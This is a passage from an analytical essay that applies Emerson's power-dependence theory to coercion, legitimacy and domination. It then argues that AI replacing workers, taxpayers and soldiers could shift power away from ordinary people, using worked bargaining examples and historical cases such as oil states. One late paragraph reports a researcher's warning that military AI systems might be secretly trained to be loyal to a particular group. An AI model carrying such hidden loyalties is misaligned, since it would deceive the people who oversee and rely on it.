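David Willer's elementary theory classifies relations by what the parties can do to each other. As Emanuelson describes it, both parties in an exchange provide a benefit. In coercion, one party threatens harm and the other provides a benefit to avoid it. In conflict, both can do harm.

Emanuelson and Willer argue in *External Threat as Coercion* that coercion is not a form of exchange. When a buyer and seller agree, each gives the other something, but when a coercer and victim agree, only the victim gives anything up. Without an agreement, nothing happens between the buyer and seller, but the coercer harms the victim.

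In their standard example, the victim has 10 points. The coercer can destroy all 10 but loses 1 himself if he does, and this is what happens if they reach no agreement. If the victim pays him P points to avoid punishment, she is 10 − P better off than if he punished her, and he is P + 1 better off. These gains are equal when P is 4.5, which is also what Willer's resistance equation predicts.

The equi-dependence formula can thus handle a threat, as long as the analyst sets the victim's outside option to what she would have after punishment. If the analyst instead uses what the victim would have if she had never met the coercer, the formula implies that she has no reason to pay anything. The robbery example involves the same choice between two baselines.

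In experiments with one coercer and five victims, the coercer received an average of 5.39 points per victim. When he could seize a victim's points instead of destroying them, the average rose to 8.41. He could punish only two of the five, but each punishment now gained him up to 9 points, so the victims could not doubt that he would punish. They competed to avoid being one of the two who offered least, which raised their payments.

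This is the same bidding that makes the middle person strong in a three-person line, except that the victims bid to avoid harm rather than to avoid being left without a deal. A coercer therefore doesn't need the capacity to punish everyone. The contrast with Molm's results also makes sense, because her participants risked losing a partner's rewards when they punished, while this coercer profited.

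Protection is harder to classify. If a mafia protects a shopkeeper from local thugs for a fee, the shopkeeper would be worse off without it. If the mafia offers protection from itself, that is ordinary coercion. Emanuelson and Willer tested the first kind by having a coercer charge five people for protection against an outsider. When the five did not have to compete to make the best offer, the protector received 4.02 points per person, less than the 5.3 the resistance equation predicted and less than a coercer got by making the threat directly. Perhaps people took the outside threat less seriously, or saw that the protector did not control it. When they had to compete, protectors and direct coercers did about equally well.

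In the experiment, everyone could see where the threat came from. Outside the laboratory, rulers may exaggerate a foreign threat to win support, and citizens often cannot check the claim. An analyst who asks citizens how much they depend on their ruler for safety may then be measuring the effect of that exaggeration.

### What to record separately

An analyst can distinguish dependence from force by asking what would happen if the other party disappeared, and then what further harm it could do if it stayed. The table shows the answers for three of the earlier cases.

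| Question | Operator and firm | Patient and physician | Victim and robber |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the first party lose if the other disappeared? | $800 a month | life | nothing |
| What further harm could the other do? | a bad reference, costing $300 a month | little | death |
| What would doing that harm cost the other? | perhaps a lawsuit | a career | perhaps prison |
| Would leaving prevent the harm? | no | yes | only if the victim got away |

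The first row measures dependence, and the other three describe coercive power. The analyst should answer the same questions for the other party, since Lawler's results show that a weaker side's capacity to do harm can affect how both sides behave. A record of how often each side has actually punished the other is also useful, because Molm's participants left much of their capacity to harm unused.

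Baldwin noted that writers on power often overlook the burden that punishing others places on the punisher, although even a criminal has to commit a crime to get what he wants. A ruler who relies on soldiers to punish people has to keep the soldiers willing, and automated coercion could reduce that need.

### The dean and the car

Force can make people comply with a demand they reject. Legitimacy matters when people comply because they, or those around them, accept that someone is entitled to make the demand. Emerson tried to derive legitimacy from coalitions.

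Emerson's example is a university dean who tells a professor to hand in his grades on time. The professor has to comply because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean threatened to punish him for refusing to polish the dean's private car, the same colleagues would side with the professor. Emerson called power that the group backs in this way authority. The group also limits it, so a person with authority can use it only in ways that the group's norms allow. He also has a duty to use it, because the group has commissioned him to act on its behalf.

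The example shows a gap in any measure based on two parties alone. The dean may control the same promotions and budgets in both cases, so the professor depends on him equally, but the dean can enforce one demand and not the other. An analyst therefore has to ask, for each kind of demand, who would support the dean and who would support the professor. Because the answer can change with the demand, a single figure cannot represent the dean's power over the professor.

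Baldwin traced a related idea to Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, who described political authority as an exchange in which citizens obey in return for effective government. Blau added that individuals often obey the law to gain their peers' approval, and that the community's norms help the government enforce it. On this account, a government can lose authority even with its army intact if enough people stop supporting its demands.

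One objection is that a group can support an unjust rule. If most residents of a town want the police to keep a minority out of the town's schools, a coalition backs the officer who enforces the rule. He has authority by Emerson's reasoning, although the rule is indefensible. The example of the dean does not raise this problem because most readers already agree with the faculty about grades and cars.

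Emerson could fairly answer that he was explaining how authority works, not when it is justified. But then "legitimate" in his theory means only that a group supports something. He knew that rulers try to create such support. In a footnote, he quoted the sociologist C. Wright Mills on leaders who justify their rule by appealing to gods or the will of the people, and argued that these appeals are also a way to gather collective support against challengers.

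An imbalance of power can produce support for a demand. Emerson expected that cost reduction, in which weaker people learn to mind demands less, would help move a group toward consensus. If the excluded families in the town stop protesting because protest has only brought them trouble, a survey might find wide acceptance of the rule. An analyst should therefore record who supports a demand and what would happen to them if they opposed it, and should argue separately about whether the demand is just.

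Blegen and Lawler (1989), in *Power and bargaining in authority-client relations*, added legitimacy to power-dependence theory. They predicted that a client's response to an authority's refusal would depend on the combination of each side's power and the reason the client saw for the refusal. For example, a person refused housing might appeal if she thinks the official misread a rule, but protest publicly if she thinks he dislikes her.

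### When an imbalance becomes domination

Political philosophers have used dependence to define domination, a term that usually implies a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives slavery, tyranny and men's power over women in patriarchal societies as standard examples of domination. Lovett holds in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them.

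*Democracy, domination and the distribution of power* (Pansardi, 2016) divides Lovett's definition of domination into three conditions: dependence, an imbalance of power and arbitrariness. In the sense Lovett takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, power is arbitrary if its holder can use it without anyone else controlling or checking the decision. Power can be arbitrary even if its holder does no harm with it. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could become cruel tomorrow.

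The definition also implies that a large imbalance is not by itself domination. Suppose two towns each have one hospital that can treat kidney failure. In one, the director can turn away any patient he dislikes. In the other, doctors must admit patients by medical need, and an independent panel can overturn a refusal. Patients in both towns would die without their hospital, and neither hospital depends much on any one patient. The power imbalance is the same in both towns, but only the first director can withhold treatment at will.

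Pansardi rejects Lovett's view that arbitrariness is a separate condition of domination. Drawing on the political scientist Mario Stoppino, she treats domination as the extreme end of a scale of imbalance, where one person controls everything important that another needs and the other has nothing to offer in return. On this view, arbitrariness follows from the imbalance. She compares a dominant person to a monopolist who can set any price because there are no outside constraints.

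The comparison supports Pansardi only if nothing constrains the firm. A water company may be a household's sole supplier and still have to charge what a regulator allows. Pansardi could respond that the regulator is a source of power for the household, so a complete measure would show a smaller imbalance. She could also point out that a company rich enough to influence the regulator may be free in practice to charge what it likes. These are good reasons to look beyond the two parties and beyond written rules. But dependence is already difficult to measure when the analyst counts only alternatives, and an analyst who added every legal check to the same figure could not tell from it whether a household was safe because it had another supplier or a good regulator.

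Keeping Lovett's conditions separate is therefore more useful, as they also suggest different remedies. The independent panel makes the hospital's power less arbitrary without giving patients anywhere else to go. A second hospital would reduce their dependence even if both directors could still refuse patients at will. Pansardi reports that Lovett favours an unconditional basic income, paid whether or not people work. A worker who lost her job would still lose her whole wage, so the simple measure of dependence in dollars would not change. But the loss would matter less to her if she could still pay for food and rent.

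## What the theory predicts as AI replaces people the powerful rely on

In Emerson's example of the three children, B lost power over A when A found someone else to play with. Artificial intelligence could similarly weaken workers by giving employers another way to get work done. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argue that this loss of power could extend to whole populations, because governments and companies have looked after people partly out of need for their work, taxes and military service. Emerson's equations make each argument's assumptions easier to see, although neither work starts from his theory.

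### The employer's new outside option

Suppose an employer and a worker can divide 24 points, and the worker has no outside option. Let O be what the employer could make by using AI instead of the worker, after paying for the AI. Under equi-dependence, each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus, so the worker's balanced share is (24 − O) / 2. The last two columns of the table show what each side would lose by leaving a split of 12 points each.

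| Employer's points with AI alone | Worker's balanced share | Employer's balanced share | Employer's power advantage | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| 12 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 2 | 22 | 20 | 4 |
| above 24 | no deal | no deal | – | – |

The worker would lose 12 points by leaving in each of the first three rows, so the employer's power over her does not change. Her power over the employer falls, and by the third row it is negative, because an employer who pays her 12 points could make 8 more by replacing her. The relation becomes more unequal and easier for the employer to end.

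Few people could live on the 2 points in the third row. Drago and Laine cite the economic writer Matthew Barnett's argument that people, unlike machines, have a minimum wage set by biology. If the worker could get 5 points from benefits and odd jobs, she would refuse anything less, and they could reach a deal only while the employer could make no more than 19 points with AI alone. Wages may therefore fall less than in the table, but jobs may disappear sooner.

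The employer's outside option, O, improves when AI gets cheaper or more capable. If AI can do the whole 24 points' worth of work, O is 12 when the AI costs 12 points to run and 20 when it costs 4. That drop in running cost cuts the worker's balanced share by two-thirds, from 6 to 2, even if the AI's abilities stay the same.

AI can also make the worker more productive, which raises the value of the deal. She gains whenever AI adds more to that value than to what the employer could make alone. The example below uses invented numbers to show how her share might change.

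| Use of AI | Value of the deal | Employer's points with AI alone | Worker's balanced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| AI assists the worker | 40 | 8 | 16 |
| AI does most of the work | 48 | 40 | 4 |
| AI works better alone | 50 | 55 | no deal |

In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which both 2025 works cite, wages similarly rise for a time and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. In another of their scenarios, AI never takes over some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Rising pay in the first years of AI use is therefore compatible with either outcome.

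Unlike a rival worker, an AI system can work for many firms at once, as long as there are enough chips and electricity to run more copies. The machine operator's position improved when a boatyard hired the two people competing with her, because they were no longer free to take her job. An AI system rented by one firm is still available to her employer. Her other possible employers can use it too, so her outside option falls. Suppose she could get 8 points elsewhere and her employer could make 12 with AI. Her balanced share is then 10, but if the same AI cuts her outside option to 2, her share drops to 7.

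These shares probably overstate the employer's gains, partly because people care about fairness. In most experiments, the stronger side gained less than equi-dependence predicted. An employer who never meets the people it replaces may care less about fairness, though no experiment described so far has tested this.

### Whether people still need what the powerful control

When the stronger side comes to need the weaker side less, the consequences vary with what happens to the weaker side's dependence. Suppose a mine replaces its miners with machines. In one town, the mine owns the houses and the water supply, so the families still need it but have nothing to offer in return. In another, the families own farms and can live without the mine. The table gives invented figures for both towns, and for a third where payments from the mine become the former miners' only income.

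| Situation | Families' dependence on the mine | Mine's dependence on the families | Mine's power advantage | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| The mine owns houses and water | 10 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Families live on the mine's payments | 16 | 2 | 14 | 18 |
| Families own farms | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Anyone who claims that AI will concentrate power assumes that most people will resemble the families in the second or third row. This assumption is more plausible for some goods than for others. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that thinking, entertainment and mood-altering drugs could become cheap while AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Drago and Laine similarly expect cafe chains to fail while landlords and energy companies earn more than ever. In that case, a family might no longer need a lawyer or a tutor but would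 depend on its landlord as much as before.

The parties in the last row are more equal but not necessarily safe. When two parties hardly need each other, neither can influence the other by threatening to leave. The farming families could not stop the mine from polluting their river by refusing to work there. The mine could also use force against them, since it can coerce people who did not depend on it beforehand.

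### Where the 2025 arguments match Emerson's

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting. The other is the institutions' need for human participation. Firms need workers, who then have money to spend as customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this second influence because they have never seen a society without it. They argue that it disappears once machines can replace people, and that deliberate action weakens too, since a strike, for example, puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the workers.

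This is very close to Emerson's P_BA = D_AB, with citizens as B and the state as A, although Kulveit and colleagues do not cite him. AI makes revenue and order more available from a source other than citizens, without changing how much a government values them. Availability from other sources is the second of Emerson's two determinants of dependence.

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. Technology firms in Silicon Valley, for example, provided free meals and laundry because programmers were scarce and could leave. Drago and Laine predict that organizations with AI that can replace workers will lose the incentive to invest in people, which they call the "intelligence curse". The first reason, that people bring in taxes or profits,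 is dependence in Emerson's sense. The second mixes dependence with a capacity to do harm, and the two can change separately, as when a government no longer needs a city's taxes but still fears its riots.

They also answer the common objection that people will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but a state that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Power-dependence theory would call this a positive connection, like the one between the fruit wholesaler's supplier and her customer. The state's need for teachers depends on its need for the workers they train, so teachers can lose power even if no machine can teach.

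Emerson's theory fits less well where Kulveit and colleagues write about whole systems. An economy has no goals, so it makes no sense to ask how much it would lose without workers. An analyst has to name the firms or governments involved and estimate dependence for each. This leaves out Kulveit and colleagues' point that competition may force every firm to replace people even if no owner likes the overall result. A network calculation can represent some of this, because each firm's decision lowers what its workers could get from the others, but it takes the firms' goals as given.

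In both arguments, neglect does not follow from lost dependence alone. If a government stops needing its citizens, it loses one reason to treat them well, but officials may have others, including law, conviction and affection for their own families. Parents, for example, look after children who bring in no income. Drago and Laine acknowledge that cultures and institutions are powerful and slow to change, but they claim, based on history, that incentives outweigh them in the long run.

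### Taxpayers and voters

A state's sources of revenue give a rough idea of how much it depends on its workers. Drago and Laine report that in 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. They suggest that other countries' sources of revenue will come to resemble those of Norway and Saudi Arabia as AI companies replace workers as the main source of tax.

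The share is easy to look up but does not measure dependence well. A supermarket chain pays company tax out of what it earns by employing people and selling to them, so part of that 11.5% would also disappear if people stopped working. A better measure would be an estimate of how much revenue would remain if, for example, half of all workers lost their wages. A government that could replace most of the loss by taxing AI companies depends little on those workers, regardless of how much of its revenue they provide today.

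Redistribution could make citizens more dependent on the state. If people lose their wages and live on state payments, they are in the position shown in the third row of the mining table. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, which gains economic leverage over its citizens just as it stops needing their taxes. People might be richer than they are now, but they would have little to withhold if the government reduced the payments.

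People whose work is automated would still have votes. Candidates need votes whether or not the voters work, so elections could preserve some dependence after automation. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organization Forethought, doubts that this would be enough. In *Extreme power concentration*, she worries that elections could come too rarely to keep up with events, while lobbying and false information distort the results. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that Americans would probably keep the vote. But she imagined parties using biased AI systems to choose candidates, who then compete to offer the most generous payments while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. In this scenario, politicians depend on voters as much as ever, but voters have lost influence because the politicians no longer control the important decisions.

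### Soldiers and police

Even a totalitarian state depends on people to staff its security services and carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues identify two limits that follow from this dependence. A government cannot do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits its police and soldiers, and those police and soldiers can refuse particular orders.

The number of people a ruler needs matters, as well as how much he needs each one. Suppose he has 1,500 soldiers and needs 1,000 of them to carry out an order to put down a protest. The order fails if more than 500 refuse. If machines take over nine-tenths of the work, he needs only 100 soldiers, and the order fails only if more than 1,400 refuse. He can choose the 100 most loyal and ignore the rest. A few technicians may become very hard to replace, but most soldiers can no longer stop him by refusing.

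Hadshar applies the same reasoning to any large undertaking. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone planning something on that scale has had to persuade many people that it was at least acceptable. A small group that could use AI workers instead might not need to persuade anyone.

The protesters may not depend on the ruler, but they would have more to fear from him once he no longer needed many soldiers to obey him. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could help a state predict unrest and stop it early, which would make the threat of revolt less credible.

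### What oil revenue did to states

Oil-producing countries offer the nearest historical comparison, because a government funded by oil can do without most of its citizens' taxes. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. He also found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending had reduced the pressure for democracy, and that oil had paid for stronger security forces.

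Comparisons between countries can mislead, because a badly governed country may fail to develop other industries and so end up relying on oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over long periods, often from before they began producing oil or minerals. They found that growing reliance on resources did not make countries less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined their data and found that oil did hinder moves towards democracy after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that had gone to foreign companies.

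The timing makes sense if dependence is the cause, since oil reduces a ruler's need for taxpayers only once the ruler receives the revenue. But Andersen and Ross proposed this explanation after the longer comparison had contradicted Ross's earlier result, so it deserves less weight than a prediction would.

Rulers with similar oil incomes have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocrat who ruled for decades. Oman expanded its public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people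 stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to the threat of revolt. Oman's ruler did not need taxes from his people, but he still needed them not to rebel. A measure based only on revenue would have given the two countries similar scores despite this difference. Drago and Laine accept the explanation but doubt that it offers much hope for people in autocracies with advanced AI. A ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them when the fear passes, and surveillance and autonomous weapons might remove that fear altogether.

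Norway shows that a state can have large oil revenues and remain democratic. Its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite work by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. If AI revenue acts like oil revenue, countries that are already democratic should be the most resistant to this decline.

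The comparison with oil states may understate the effect of AI. Oil states still need people to run their ministries, armies and hospitals, and they have reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace officials and soldiers as well as taxpayers, and it will not run out. But oil production never needed many workers, whereas AI has spread through economies that already employ almost everyone who wants a job, and those workers can vote and organise during the change.

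### Conscription and the right to vote

Mass armies shifted dependence the other way, because rulers needed ordinary men to fight. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that inequality falls as a larger share of the population takes part in war. Drago and Laine describe an ancient example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford the best weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

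Some extensions of the vote fit this pattern. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", and a reform later that decade gave most men the vote. In 1918, after conscripting millions, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men. But Prussia had conscripted men since 1814 and until 1918 kept a voting system that gave richer taxpayers' votes more weight. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Military dependence was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the vote, though it may have helped.

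Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, tested a related idea using data on inheritance tax in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. Top rates rose when countries mobilised for mass warfare, but there was little sign that they rose when more people gained the vote. This suggests that people won concessions because governments needed them as soldiers, and that the vote alone did not win these concessions. However, governments also needed money to fight, so some might have taxed the rich heavily even if they had hired all their soldiers from abroad.

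Dependence can also lead a state to control people more closely. Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, argues that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts in order to teach obedience. Kulveit and colleagues cite this work to support their claim that states educated people because they needed them. It does, but states partly needed people who would not rebel.

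The period after governments stopped needing mass armies is more relevant to AI. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone. Perhaps people need much less leverage to keep a right than to win it, once courts, parties and habit protect it. But both governments still relied on the same people as workers and taxpayers. No country has yet stopped needing soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once, so we cannot tell from history what would happen if one did.

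### How much work still needed people in late 2026

AI companies should be among the first to need fewer people, since they have early access to the best systems and much of their work is programming. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on one of its models, concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole. It found that AI had taken over some parts of the work but people remained involved.

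That is good evidence that the company still needed researchers and programmers, but it does not show how many. If each programmer can supervise three times as many code changes as before, the company can produce the same amount with a third of the staff, even if a person is still involved in every change. The company could depend heavily on its programmers as a group while finding each one easier to replace, just as a supermarket can replace one cashier more easily than all of them.

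The situation was also changing quickly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports a 29 November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent progress. This is more optimistic than the October report, but both could be true if AI was speeding up work that people still directed.

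In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the frontier of AI's research abilities as "jagged". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI said people were still central to AI development. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. Such spending makes most sense if the person directing the agents adds a great deal, so the company may depend more than before on its best researchers even as it needs fewer people for routine checks.

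Evidence from the wider economy is harder to interpret. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (February 2026) reports that the main white-collar industries in the United States, including finance, information and business services, had been losing jobs since late 2022, after growing steadily in the 2010s. These industries accounted for over 40% of the country's output, and they were producing more with fewer people, as one would expect if employers had come to need office workers less.

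But the institute attributed the decline only partly to AI. It also pointed to companies correcting their excessive hiring during the pandemic and streamlining their operations. Few firms could have replaced many office workers with AI when the decline began in late 2022, so at least the early part probably had other causes. Drago and Laine expected companies to stop hiring junior staff first, because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone, and to cut more senior jobs later. A fall in total employment cannot confirm this, because unfilled posts and dismissals both reduce the total.

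A count of jobs is an indirect measure of dependence. The theory predicts that workers' terms will worsen while they still have jobs, as their share falls from 12 to 6 to 2. Researchers could compare the pay of new recruits in occupations where AI can do much of the work with pay in similar occupations where it can't. They could also ask employers how long a vacancy could stay open before it became costly. If firms that used to replace a departing analyst within a month now wait a year without losing business, they depend less on analysts, even if the total number of analysts has hardly changed.

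### Slow organizations and remaining bottlenecks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, an employer's real outside option may be much weaker than AI demonstrations suggest.

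The calculation can include such delays as a cost of switching. Suppose an employer could make 20 points a round with AI alone, but only after spending 80 points on reorganizing. Over ten rounds, that cost averages 8 points a round, so the employer's outside option is 12 and the worker's balanced share is 6. Over 40 rounds, it averages only 2 points a round, and her share is 3. Slow change therefore protects workers most when employers plan only a short time ahead or expect to have to reorganize again soon. It protects them less against a large firm that can wait for the savings.

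Some steps in a process may still need people after AI has taken over the rest. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes human review as the next bottleneck in software, since AI can write code faster than people can check it. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found AI was helping scientists less with laboratory work than with other parts of research. The people who still do these steps can become more important, because much of the output can't be used or developed further until they have done their part.

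When there is a task AI can't do, the employer still needs a human, but the people who can do it gain power and higher pay only if they are scarce. Suppose AI does everything on a project worth 240 points except the final safety check. If only one engineer is qualified to do the check, the employer can make nothing without her, and the balanced share is 120 points each. If two are qualified and the employer needs only one, they are in the position of the two outer people in a three-person line, and the employer can take nearly all 240 points.

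Observers disagree about how long such bottlenecks will last. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some participants expected fully automated AI research to arrive soon and others saw AI as one more tool for programmers. The disagreement matters beyond AI companies, because automated research could shorten the time before AI can do other workers' jobs too.

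### Whom the powerful would need instead

An employer that replaces its workers with AI starts to depend on the AI's supplier. The earlier calculations treated the price of AI as fixed, but the supplier bargains too. Suppose one company offers AI that would make the employer 30 points and costs almost nothing to run, while a worker with no other job option would make it 24. The employer could hire the worker for almost nothing, so its outside option against the supplier is 24. The two split the surplus of 6 equally, so the employer gets 27 points and the supplier gets 3.

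Now suppose the workers have moved away or lost their skills. The employer's outside option is 0, so the balanced division with the supplier is 15 each. The employer has lost 12 points because it can no longer hire people instead. Kulveit and colleagues warn that what they call anticipatory disinvestment could bring this about. If firms and students expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, and the human alternative disappears early. If a second supplier offered equally good AI, the two suppliers would have to compete, and the employer could keep nearly all 30 points.

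Drago and Laine expect control to rest with a few AI companies, the states where they are based, and the firms that provide chips, robots, raw materials and electricity. Each could be a separate source of dependence. A government with three competing AI suppliers may still rely on a single maker of advanced chips, and all three suppliers may stop working if one region loses its electricity. The connections between these sources are positive, because models are useless without chips and chips are useless without electricity. Whoever controls the scarcest input may therefore have more power than the company that sells the AI.

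A ruler with automated security forces would also have to trust the people who built them. Hadshar warns that developers might train military systems to be secretly loyal to a particular person or group, and that an enemy might hack many systems at once. A human army can refuse an order openly, but a ruler with automated forces might not discover until a crisis that someone else controlled them.

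Even today's wealthy could lose their position. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not secure power during rapid growth, as when industrial entrepreneurs overtook the English landed aristocracy.

These new dependences limit what rulers and employers can do, but they do not replace the leverage that most people would lose. A state that relies on 50 million taxpayers has to keep a large part of the population productive and reasonably cooperative, while a state that relies on five AI companies has to satisfy those companies. The companies can also coordinate their demands far more easily than 50 million people can, and Hadshar expects a government in this position to serve mainly the companies' interests. The government's total dependence might be as high as before, so reporting only that figure would miss the change. The estimate also has to include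 whom the government depends on and what those companies still need from everyone else.

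## Which balancing operations remain open under AI

Anyone whom AI has made easier to do without can use Emerson's four balancing operations as a checklist. For example, suppose an employer and a worker can make 24 points together. The employer could make 12 without her by using AI, and she has no outside option, so her balanced share is 6. The table shows how three of the operations could raise that share, and what would happen if AI later improved enough for the employer to make 20 points without her. The remaining operation, withdrawal, changes what she needs from the job.

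| Change | Worker's balanced share | Mutual dependence | Worker's income once AI alone makes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| She gains an alternative worth 8 | 10 | 4 | 8, without the job |
| A union limits the use of AI, so the employer could make only 4 with it | 10 | 20 | 10, or 2 if the limit lapses |
| Her work becomes worth 8 more to the employer | 10 | 20 | 6 |

In the second row, the employer's outside option is 12 points and the worker's is 8, which leaves a surplus of 4. The worker gets 8 points plus half the surplus, for a total of 10, and the employer gets 14. Each extra point on her outside option adds only half a point to her share. But that option still gives her 8 points after the employer stops needing her, even if no rule protects her job.

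### An income from somewhere else

The 8 points have to come from a source that AI does not reduce. Another employer may offer her less once it can use the same AI. Unemployment benefit would count in full, because she loses it when she takes the job. An unconditional payment would not, because she receives it either way. It could still help indirectly by letting her refuse a bad offer and keep looking, or start a business.

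How long she could hold out depends on the size of the payment. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would own half of the leading AI companies and pay dividends to Americans. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he estimated the first dividends at about $1,000 per person a year. That is about ten days' pay for the machine operator, who earns $3,000 a month. The fund could not sell its shares, so it would rely on the companies' dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many of them make no profit. A payment large enough to live on would do more to reduce people's dependence on employers, but the government could undo that by cutting the payment or attaching conditions.

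Cheaper AI can help the people who use it and harm the workers it replaces. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, gives businesses and households an alternative to the large providers and so limits what those providers can charge. But employers can use it too, and cheaper AI reduces a worker's balanced share. If her share falls from 6 points to 2, she gains only if the model lets her earn more than 6 points on her own.

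Running such a model still takes chips and electricity. Public computing, in which a government lets people use its machines at low cost, would help those who cannot afford their own, but they would then depend on the government for access. Large providers could weaken both alternatives by keeping their best models closed, which would leave the free ones as poor substitutes.

### Users who cannot take their history with them

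Switching to a rival provider may have drawbacks for a user beyond any difference in subscription price. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) applies Emerson's theory to AI systems that remember their users. The provider controls a resource, the record of what a user has told the system, decided and promised. The system keeps this record after the user has forgotten most of it. As she relies on the system to remember for her, she finds it harder to manage without the record, but the system can function without her memory.

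If she cannot move the record, she has to start again with a system that has no information about her. Suppose her present assistant is worth $30 a month to her after she has paid the fee. A rival with the same fee would be worth $28 with her history and $18 without it. Her dependence is therefore $12 a month if the history stays behind and $2 if she can take it with her. Those are also the largest fee increases she would have reason to accept. The loss would shrink as the rival gathered information about her, but the present provider's record grows every year she stays.

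Dorri and Zwick predict that this kind of lock-in will help leading firms keep their customers and will concentrate the market. They expect the effect to be weaker where users have strong rights to transfer their data and providers share technical standards. They offer these predictions for others to test, and present no measurements of their own.

A provider could obey a portability law and still keep much of its advantage by handing over transcripts of every conversation without the conclusions its system has drawn from them, or by using a format that rivals cannot easily read. Portability also puts the user's privacy at risk, because a long record can reveal her fears and temptations, and every company that receives a copy could exploit it or lose it in a data breach. If she used one assistant for her finances and another for her health, she would depend less on each provider and reveal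 less to each, but neither assistant could give advice based on both kinds of information.

### Limiting the employer's use of AI

A union gains power by stopping workers from undercutting one another, but it cannot recruit an AI system. Suppose workers earn 12 points each and strike to keep that pay. Without AI, the employer loses the 12 points it earns from each worker in every round of the strike. If AI can earn the employer 12 points in place of each worker, the employer loses nothing. If AI can earn it 20, the employer gains 8 points per worker in each round of the strike. A union therefore has to win limits on automation while the employer still needs its members.

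American dockworkers had that leverage when they walked out of 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts for three days. Ships and containers back up behind a closed terminal, so each hour of a stoppage costs more than the last (Rojas, 2026, *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*). Even so, the contract that followed bans only cranes that operate without any human involvement. If one person could supervise four remote-controlled cranes, the ports could comply with the contract and still eliminate three of every four crane operator jobs.

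Other unions have negotiated over AI without stopping work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) says that unions have won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. The institute campaigns for stronger unions, so its brief is better evidence that such agreements are possible than that they are common. Two Ontario unions also sought AI protections in public-sector contracts, but employers resisted, according to an arbitration ruling described in Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

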